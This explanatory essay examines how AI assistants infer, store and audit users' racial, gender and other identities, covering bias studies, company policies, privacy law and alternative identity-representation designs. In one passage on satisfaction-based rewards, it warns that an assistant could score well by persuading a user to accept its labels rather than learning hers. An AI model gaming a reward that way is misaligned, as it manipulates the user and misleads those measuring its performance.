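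Dialect audits try to avoid this problem by keeping the content constant. Their results are mixed. Kearney and colleagues cite one study in which models recommended harsher criminal sentences for speakers of African American English, and another that found no significant effect on recommendations of universities or places to live. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that written dialect is a doubtful sign of identity. Software that converts text into a dialect can get the grammar right but leave the vocabulary unchanged, producing sentences few real speakers would write.

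Stored memories can affect answers too. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models a user profile and tested how well they understood emotional situations. The profile significantly changed the results of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Several of the stronger models did better with profiles of wealthy, well-connected people than with profiles of people facing economic or social barriers.

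Users sometimes ask for tailored advice. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) compared ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, an assistant designed to provide information for and about Black communities. ChatBlackGPT offered culturally specific resources by default. ChatGPT made similar suggestions only to Black users, including a Black woman who had asked for culturally tailored advice. Her request established that her identity was relevant, whereas the model had to guess whether a user's identity was relevant in the other audits.

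### One message, two explanations

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied messages in which people, many of them suicidal, described severe distress. The researchers added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to the start of each message and compared the replies of six models.

One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. When the added sentence was "I'm White", a model acknowledged "the added stress of financial worries and relationship difficulties". When it was "I'm an immigrant", the same model wrote of "the added stress of your immigration status and relationship challenges". The writer had not said that immigration status was a problem, and the second reply left out the worry about rent.

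That is a stereotype, because the model replaced what the person said with something it associates with the group. A useful adjustment would have still addressed the rent and perhaps asked whether immigration status was adding to the worry. Some replies in the study did adjust usefully, such as when the added sentence said that the writer was trans and a model might mention Trans Lifeline, a helpline for transgender people. The writer can ignore that suggestion, and it does not change their account of what is wrong.

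The models were about equally likely to recognise a suicide risk and suggest crisis support whatever identity the researchers added. But Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed immigrants' distress on their being immigrants in 14% of replies in one dataset and 34% in another. No model blamed a majority identity, such as white or Christian, in more than 1.1% of replies. Immigrants, who were stereotyped this way most often, were also among the least likely to receive resources meant for their group. They received them in under 3% of replies, compared with 15–28% for gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers.

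People usually mention what they think is relevant, so someone who opens a message with "I'm an immigrant" might well mean that it has something to do with the problem. By that reasoning, "I'm White" and "I'm a student" should have prompted similar guesses from the models, but they almost never did. Such a guess is also weak evidence about any one person, for the same reason that categories add little to predictions of individual preferences.

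When Goel and colleagues instructed the models to follow a protocol they had developed with a clinician, the share of replies blaming distress on a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% in the first dataset and from 3.6% to 0.8% in the second. The models also mentioned identity less overall, so some useful adjustments probably disappeared too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

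Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should normally treat a user as an adult member of the public. It should take signs that the user is a minor into account, but should not make unfounded assumptions about age from inconclusive evidence. The constitution has no matching rule about guessing gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. But it bars businesses that build on Claude from using it to discriminate illegally against users based on protected characteristics, and Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

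OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. Under it, the assistant should treat similar cases alike and not discriminate on the basis of protected traits. The facts in its answer to an objective question should also not vary with how the user phrases the question. An OpenAI model that changed its medical advice as Llama 3 did would fall short of that standard. When announcing an earlier version, OpenAI described a balance between not steering users and working to understand their goals, which includes clarifying assumptions.

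Both documents rely on the law to define which categories are protected, and the law varies by place and changes over time. Seattle, for example, banned caste discrimination in 2023, but most American cities have no such rule.

Both companies want balance by default on contested questions. Anthropic asks Claude to use neutral terms and generally to withhold its opinions where informed people disagree because of their values, but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise favours an objective point of view that describes the significant positions fairly. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias. The test includes questions on "culture and identity" and penalises answers that amplify the user's stance, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

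This guidance is hardest to follow when the dispute is about the words themselves. If a user asks whether a transgender woman should compete in women's sport, "transgender woman" and "biological male" both sound loaded to some people. Neither document classifies gender identity as a settled or an open question, or sets a specific rule for cases where a user's stored name or gender conflicts with how they now write about themselves.

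Dash and colleagues report that, under OpenAI's memory policy, ChatGPT is not supposed to store sensitive information, such as race or religion, unless the user explicitly asks it to. Yet about 7% of the memory entries they studied, roughly 144, contained data that European law specially protects. Users had visibly requested only 84 entries of any kind, so even if all 84 were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries were stored without a visible request. The count is approximate because the researchers searched for requests by keyword and used a language model to decide which entries were sensitive.

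### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A user who mentions their religion while asking for a recipe has not obviously consented to an assistant storing it. The prohibition can also cover inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name is sensitive data because it can reveal sexual orientation. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required some officials' declarations of interests to appear online.

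Gender is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but the regulation's general rules still apply to it. Companies may collect only the data they need, and people can have inaccurate data corrected. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice found that a French railway company did not need to make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to sell them a ticket. Two months later it ruled that Hungary could not demand proof of surgery before correcting the gender recorded for a transgender refugee. A gender label in a European user's profile therefore has to be necessary and open to correction.

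Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has added a narrower ban on systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits gender and age. The ban has exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Guessing someone's religion from the content of their messages is not biometric categorisation, so the GDPR covers it instead.

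In the United States, the legal rules for using a social category depend partly on who is using it. Wang notes that an algorithm's use of race faces strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply, while its use of gender faces a less demanding one. These constitutional tests apply to governments. Private companies must instead follow anti-discrimination statutes, which mostly cover particular areas such as jobs, housing and credit.

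President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of July 2025, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires vendors to supply models that are truthful and do not favour an ideology unless the user asks for it or can readily see the instruction that causes it. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as such an ideology, and counts ideas such as "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and "transgenderism" as part of it. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance putting the order into effect and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and it has no rule about guessing a user's identity.

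One of the order's complaints is that an AI model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made images celebrating those of other races. Checking this complaint requires sorting the requests by the race they mention.

### Why auditors hold categories fixed

The main practical argument for keeping categories stable is that they let evaluators detect when a system fails a particular group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest version. Suppose a test set contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and a system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and only someone who knows each person's group can see that all the errors are in B.

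To show that a gap has narrowed, an auditor also has to define the groups the same way at both dates. Suppose an assistant makes unfounded assumptions about 2% of white users, 12% of Middle Eastern or North African users and 8% of Black users, and these rates never change. The first audit counts Middle Eastern and North African users as white, as the old US standard did, and they make up a tenth of that category. The second audit counts them separately. The measured gap between white and Black users then grows from 5 to 6 percentage points, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

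| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3% | 2% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | Counted as white | 12% |
| Black | 8% | 8% |
| Gap between Black and white users | 5 points | 6 points |

The gap appears to have grown by a fifth, although the assistant treats everyone as before. The auditor can fix this by merging the two new categories, which brings the white figure back to 3%. But nobody can split the old 3% into those categories, so the auditor cannot tell whether the assistant used to treat Middle Eastern users better.

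The 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that three commercial systems for classifying faces by gender made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work showed that the study led the companies to address those gaps. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who designed the study, sorted faces by skin type instead of race, partly because racial categories vary between countries and change over time. Because they relied on a physical measurement, they did not need race to be a stable category.

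An auditor who compares results from two dates needs the categories to be the same only at those dates. But the same word can refer to different groups. In the conversations that Kearney and colleagues used, the vast majority of Black participants were from Africa, so a later audit of Black Americans would not show whether the gap they found had narrowed. The gender that a first name suggests can also change. Ashley, one of OpenAI's examples of a female name, was mainly a boy's name in the United States a century ago.

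### Whether audits entrench the categories they use

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn against collecting demographic data too readily. They argue that a form reduces race or gender to one entry and hides the history that made it matter. Audits can therefore misrepresent what belonging to a group involves. Audits also let whoever designs the categories decide what counts as unfair.

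Andrus and Villeneuve also describe more immediate dangers. Officials or companies can use demographic data to discriminate, and governments can use it to find people to deport. Many companies are reluctant to ask users their race, so they estimate it, which gives users no say in how they are classified. Andrus and Villeneuve do not oppose all collection of demographic data. They point out that many American states and localities failed to record the race of COVID-19 patients, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved.

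The privacy objection is strong, but it applies less to some audits than others. Goel and colleagues did not need to know anyone's identity, because they wrote the identities into the messages themselves. OpenAI's name test works the same way. Such audits show how a model responds to a cue, but not how it treats the real people in a group, who may give many cues or none. Measuring that requires data about users, but outside auditors can usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies deploying these systems should responsibly disclose information about their users and personalisation. To report results by race or religion, however, a company would have to collect or infer that information about its users.

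There is much less evidence that audits make people identify more strongly with a category. The Indians who petitioned census officials about their caste stood to gain rank, and those who moved into Punjab's listed tribes could gain access to land. A user gains nothing from a label in an auditor's spreadsheet and may never learn of it. If the assistant cannot see the label, the user gets the same answers as before. Those answers could change if the company reuses the audit data for personalisation, so the data needs to be kept separate from that process.

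Audits do more to entrench the list of groups companies pay attention to. The name test that OpenAI repeats for new models, including GPT-5.6, compares male names with female ones, though its 2024 study also covered four racial and ethnic groups. A company could improve its score on this test for years without learning anything about how its models treat non-binary people or Muslims. The largest effect that Goel and colleagues found was for immigrants, and an audit limited to gender and race would have missed it.

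## Ways to represent identity in a value-learning system

A designer who expects users' identities to change can represent them in at least five ways. An assistant can store a permanent label or a dated self-description that expires. It can sort users into groups that it finds in their data and re-estimates regularly. It can use no categories and learn only from each person's choices. Or it can keep several category schemes, each for a particular place and purpose.

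An invented user, Ana, illustrates how these designs differ. She grew up in São Paulo and calls herself *parda*, roughly "brown". This is one of five colour or race categories on the Brazilian census and the usual one for people of mixed ancestry. At 30 she tells her assistant this, moves to Boston, and keeps the same assistant until she is 40. American forms have no such category. Her colleagues take her for Latina, and strangers sometimes take her for Black. By 35 she describes herself as Afro-Latina, except on visits home, when she still calls herself *parda*.

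### A permanent label

In the simplest design, Ana enters her race once and the system uses that answer in every later conversation. This takes only one profile field, and the entry is correct at first. It may also slightly improve early guesses about her tastes, when the system has seen few of her choices and a group average should get the most weight.

When she needs help with an American job application, the assistant has to translate "parda", and "Hispanic", "Black" and "two or more races" would all be guesses. Benthall and Haynes (2019) point out in *Racial categories in machine learning* that migrants can be put in a category they have never used. For example, a Latin American of European descent becomes "Hispanic" on moving to the United States. Brazilians are even harder to classify, because American officials have generally not counted them as Hispanic but many of them tick the box.

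A permanent label also leaves out how a person's behaviour changes from one setting to another. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, study simulated people, which companies use to test surveys and products before asking real customers. Each simulated person has a fixed written profile. Harry and Feng imagine a city using such profiles to test a flood warning. A resident who distrusts officials may ignore the city's text message but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A model given the profile "distrusts authorities" would predict that no warning could work.

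One proof shows that, under two assumptions, a fixed profile can capture how a person's group typically responds to a situation, but not how that particular person's response differs. More detail or a larger model would not help. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, because a fixed profile, unlike a one-word label, could in principle list how someone behaves at work, at home and in an emergency.

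### Labels that a system learns from use

Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, argue that machine learning wrongly treats identity as discrete, static and essential.

Treating identity as discrete means putting everyone in one of several separate boxes. Replacing the boxes with a scale would solve only part of the problem, because measuring Ana's skin colour does not show how far she identifies with any race. Treating identity as static means assuming that the right answer is the same everywhere. Lu and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want his colleagues to know whom he dates. He ticks "heterosexual" in his employer's survey, but he uses his dating profile only to meet men. An insurer that combined both sources to check whether it treated gay employees fairly would have two answers for Bob, and he would have given both deliberately. Treating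 identity as essential means assuming that the label describes an inner truth, whereas Lu and colleagues think that identity forms through interaction.

On this account, people create identity categories for certain uses, and those uses then reshape the categories. Designers of machine-learning systems interrupt this process when they choose categories that suit the model and give users no way to change them, as with the form that had no box for "asexual". This criticism applies most strongly to closed lists. An assistant that keeps notes in ordinary language can record that Ana is parda in Brazil and Afro-Latina in Boston, though it may not use the note well.

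Lu and colleagues sketch two ways to close the circle. One is multilevel optimisation, in which a system adjusts one model while allowing for the best response of another:

x* = argmin F(x, y*(x)), where y*(x) = argmin f(x, y)

Here x and y are the settings of the two models, F and f are the quantities that each should minimize, and "argmin" means the setting that does so. Lu and colleagues consider a version in which one model generates examples and the other classifies them, but this version needs people with identity labels to start from. They prefer a version in which an actor model chooses a label for a person in the current situation and a critic model estimates how well that choice will turn out. The reward could be the person's satisfaction. If Ana accepts "Brazilian" at work but changes it to "parda" when writing to her aunt, the actor learns to distinguish the two situations.

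They leave open how to measure satisfaction and how to handle identities that never came up in training. Rewarding satisfaction is also risky, because an assistant could score well by persuading Ana to accept its labels instead of learning hers. If it counted silence as satisfaction, it would misread a user who had given up correcting it.

In relational learning, the other approach Lu and colleagues sketch, members of a community describe themselves in their own words and then describe one another. A model learns how a given observer would describe a given person, rather than one correct label for each person. Ana's aunt might write "parda", a colleague "Latina" and a shop's security guard "Black". This could help explain discrimination, since the guard acts on his impression of Ana, not on how she describes herself. But 100 people would have to write 9,900 descriptions of one another, and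 the model would learn their prejudices too. Lu and colleagues accept that it would apply only to people like the participants. Ana might also object to a company collecting other people's opinions of her race.

Lu and colleagues built neither system. Harry and Feng have since tested a narrower idea, in which the situation selects one of several identities stored for a simulated person, such as parent or employee, and a language model acts it out. On data from Reddit, this came closer than fixed profiles did to how real people vary between settings, for all five personality traits tested. When they simulated a survey about advertisements for clinical trials, their design reproduced the overall effect of trust in the healthcare system, but not the survey's central finding, that the best theme for an advertisement depends on how much the reader trusts that system. No design they tested captured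 much of how particular individuals changed between settings. They know of no production system that works this way.

### A self-description that expires

Asking Ana again is a much simpler way to let her change the entry. The assistant stores her own words with the date and setting, and stops relying on them after a set period unless she confirms them. Benthall and Haynes recommend part of this for racial data, saying engineers should record who assigned each label, when, and in what circumstances. Wang adds that whether labels need to be collected again depends on the category.

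The assistant can keep an expired entry as history. *PACMI* (2026), which deals with outdated memories, counts it as an error to present an old fact as current, but not to use it as evidence about the past. If Ana asks what she put on a form before she left Brazil, "parda" is still the right answer.

Expiry dates are useful because assistants often fail to notice that something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model tested scored only 55.2%. Newer models may do better, but Ana's case is subtler. Her move makes her old address wrong, whereas "parda" remains true in Brazil but doesn't fit American forms. *STALE* supports the reason for using expiry dates, but it didn't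 test whether they work.

### How long to wait before asking again

Suppose that a share r of the people with a label stop using it each year and none return to it. After t years, a share (1 − r)ᵗ of the labels are still right, so 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ are out of date. To keep that below 5%, the assistant should ask again after

t = ln(0.95) / ln(1 − r) years

The system would ask people again after 8.1 years if their answers changed at 0.63% a year, the rate implied by ten-year changes in US census answers about race and Hispanic origin. It would ask again after about nine months at 6.5% a year, the rate implied by the Stockholm figures for bisexual people, and after less than five months at about 13% a year, the rate implied by the UK figures for bisexual people.

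Misreporting makes these intervals too short, because surveys count wrong answers as changes. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) recommends stating and testing assumptions about measurement error before using any measurement of people. If half the changes recorded in the census were errors, the true rate at which labels go out of date would be about 0.31% a year, and the assistant could wait nearly 17 years. The correction could be even larger for bisexual people, since errors distort small groups most.

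Asking users more often does not make each answer more reliable. Showing users their old answer and asking whether it still fits would catch some accidental errors, but not deliberate misreports. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging several answers from the same man would not remove that error. Likewise, someone who hides their orientation from workplace software will probably do so every time it asks.

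A schedule based on these rates could also offend people. Using the Stockholm figures, the assistant would question straight users about every eight years and bisexual users every nine months, which could suggest that bisexual people have to keep proving their identity. An average rate also doesn't show when changes happen. If Ana gives her label at 30, the assistant would next ask her at 38, although her move made the question relevant almost immediately. It would be better to ask her after the move, or when a form requires an answer.

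### Groups found in the data

Benthall and Haynes propose a method that looks for segregation directly and needs no racial labels. They argue that a system that ignores race reproduces the inequality of the society it learns from, while one that uses racial labels to correct this reinforces categories they consider unequal by definition. They also argue that segregation sustains those categories. People assign others to races and live, study and work apart, which leads to unequal outcomes that seem to confirm that the races differ.

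The usual measure, the dissimilarity index, compares where two groups live:

D = ½ · Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals. If 80 of 100 white residents and 20 of 100 Black residents live in one district, and everyone else lives in another, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. Calculating it requires knowing everyone's race. Benthall and Haynes instead start from things that lead people to assign a race, namely appearance, class and national origin:

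1. Record these features for each person as ones and zeros.
2. Add them up for each district and adjust for its size.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between districts, known as the first principal component.
4. Score each person on that combination, and put everyone above a cut-off in one group.

In a simplified example, 80% of the people in one district have dark skin, 70% have low incomes and 10% were born abroad. In the other district, the figures are 20%, 30% and 10%. The method weights each feature by the difference between the districts, which gives 0.6 for dark skin, 0.4 for low income and 0 for being born abroad. A dark-skinned resident scores 1.0 with a low income and 0.6 with a high one, while a light-skinned resident with a low income scores 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore separates people by skin colour, even though nobody labelled anyone by race.

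Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version that compares pairs of connected people in a social network instead of districts. Engineers would use the resulting groups to check that a system treats segregated people similarly, and would re-estimate the groups as the population changes. Benthall and Haynes had not implemented or tested the design. They admit that the groups might not match any race that people recognise, though they would welcome discovering a form of segregation that had no name.

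Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, accept Benthall and Haynes's account of the problem but reject their solution. They argue that race still has power in society, so measuring something else leaves the problem unaddressed. Groups based on where people live may also make little sense in a study of courts, schools or employers. And people will interpret race-like groups as races anyway, just as customers of DNA-testing companies do with their ancestry results. Their point about power is especially strong for audits, because a guard who follows Ana around a shop is reacting to the race he thinks she is, not to a principal component. The method also requires sensitive data, since Benthall and Haynes suggest taking information about appearance from photographs.

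Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) later tested a related method on real decisions in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to select students it suspected of wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. The researchers used software to divide 214,599 students into groups that differed in how often the agency's rule rated them high-risk.

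| Group | Rated high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% |

The software found this pattern without using anyone's origin. But the researchers could link it to migration only because the national statistics office supplied figures on where students' families came from. Even in the group with the most high-risk ratings, an estimated 59% of students had no non-European background, so group membership would be a poor substitute for data on origin.

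Google tried regularly updated groups on a larger scale in 2021 with FLoC, which it cancelled in 2022. FLoC put Chrome users with similar browsing over the previous week into groups of at least 2,000, so that advertisers could target groups instead of individuals. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, recreated the system with a year of browsing data from over 90,000 American devices. Browsing habits differed by race and income, but the groups reflected neither any better than chance. That protects privacy, but it also means an auditor could not have used those groups to find racial discrimination.

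Updating the groups created another privacy problem, because few of the many people who share a group in any one week move through the same groups in the same order. Berke and Calacci assumed weekly updates and found that the sequence of groups was unique for more than half of the devices after three weeks and for over 95% after four.

Such a system might register Ana's move within weeks by grouping her with other new arrivals who ask about visas and winter coats. It could also represent groups that no form lists. But her group would have no name, and the assistant would still have no information about how she describes herself.

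### Only the person's own choices

An assistant can also store no identity category and learn from Ana's choices, roughly as many recommender systems do. It starts with no information about her, but a few choices reveal more about her tastes than her race would. After she moves to Boston, her choices in São Paulo become a worse guide to what she wants, and the more slowly the assistant learns, the longer its predictions stay out of date.

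*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on ten simulated users, each with 15 months of activity across 16 apps. The systems had to infer the users' current circumstances, habits and preferences from their behaviour. None of them both kept the facts that stayed true and replaced those that changed. Over 93% of the failures came from what the system retrieved from memory rather than from the model that wrote the answer. The users' jobs and routines changed but their demographics stayed fixed, so the test did not cover changes of identity.

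Choices are poor evidence when someone cares about the identity itself. No number of restaurant bookings will show that Ana wants to be described as "Afro-Latina" in a conference biography. She would have to tell the assistant, and it would then need somewhere to store her answer.

Leaving out categories does not prevent discrimination either. The Dutch rule did not use students' origins, yet its unequal effects went unnoticed for over ten years, until the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. A system can also rebuild a category from behaviour. Benthall and Haynes describe how Facebook, which did not ask users their race, sorted them by "ethnic affinity" according to the pages and posts they engaged with. Advertisers could then exclude those groups from housing advertisements.

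### Several schemes side by side

Ana's different answers do not conflict if each has its own place and purpose. Hanna and colleagues reproduce a list of ways to measure race, with the questions each one suits. Someone's own description is useful for studying attitudes and voting, the box they tick on a form for population and disease statistics, and the race that others take them for when studying discrimination. An assistant that followed this approach might store four entries for Ana:

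| What it records | When to use it | Ana's entry | Her age at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category on Brazilian forms | Brazilian official business | Parda | 30 |
| Boxes on American forms | American applications and surveys | Hispanic or Latino; Black | 31 |
| The race she thinks Americans take her for | Checks for discrimination | Latina, sometimes Black | 33 |
| Her own words | Conversation, biographies | Afro-Latina | 35 |

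This design lets engineers add a category scheme without altering the old ones, but it needs more answers from Ana and a rule for choosing between them. If she renews her passport at the Brazilian consulate in Boston, a rule based on location would pick the American entry, while a rule based on purpose would pick the Brazilian one. The assistant also cannot infer one entry from another, since two Brazilians who both call themselves parda may tick different boxes in the United States. Wang warns that mismatched category schemes cause problems when engineers combine datasets.

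Health researchers and sociologists already use different measures of race for different questions. Hanna and colleagues list these measures to guide fairness research, not to plan an assistant, so there is little evidence of how well a product could choose among them.

### How the designs compare for Ana

The table compares the designs over Ana's ten years with the assistant. The judgements are rough, and they assume that she answers honestly.

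| Design | Early accuracy | Outdated labels | Room for new categories | Privacy | Detecting discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent label | Slight help with tastes | Build up every year | None with a closed list | One sensitive entry, kept indefinitely | Possible while the label fits |
| Expiring self-description | Slight help with tastes | Limited, if the interval is right | Good, in her own words | One sensitive entry, with a time limit | Possible once someone sorts the descriptions into groups |
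| Re-estimated groups | Poor until data arrives | No fixed labels, but groups from different years are hard to compare | Good, though the groups have no names | Needs much data, and sequences can identify her | Uncertain without labels to check against |
| Own choices only | Poor for the first few choices | No labels, but old choices mislead | No list to extend | No stated race, but her history may reveal it | Not possible without outside labels |
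| Several schemes | Slight help with tastes, best for forms | Each entry needs its own date | Good | Most sensitive entries | Best, because one entry records how others see her |

Privacy and the ability to detect discrimination are the hardest to combine. The several-schemes design is the most useful to an auditor because it stores the most about Ana's race, which would also make a leak more damaging.

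A system can represent identity differently for different tasks. Ana's assistant could suggest restaurants based on her past choices, describe her in her own most recent words, and ask her which boxes to tick when an American form requires an answer. The company could check for discrimination using labels that volunteers provide separately, without giving those labels to the assistant. But recent immigrants may be less willing than other users to tell a company about their background, in which case the audit would have the least data on people like Ana.
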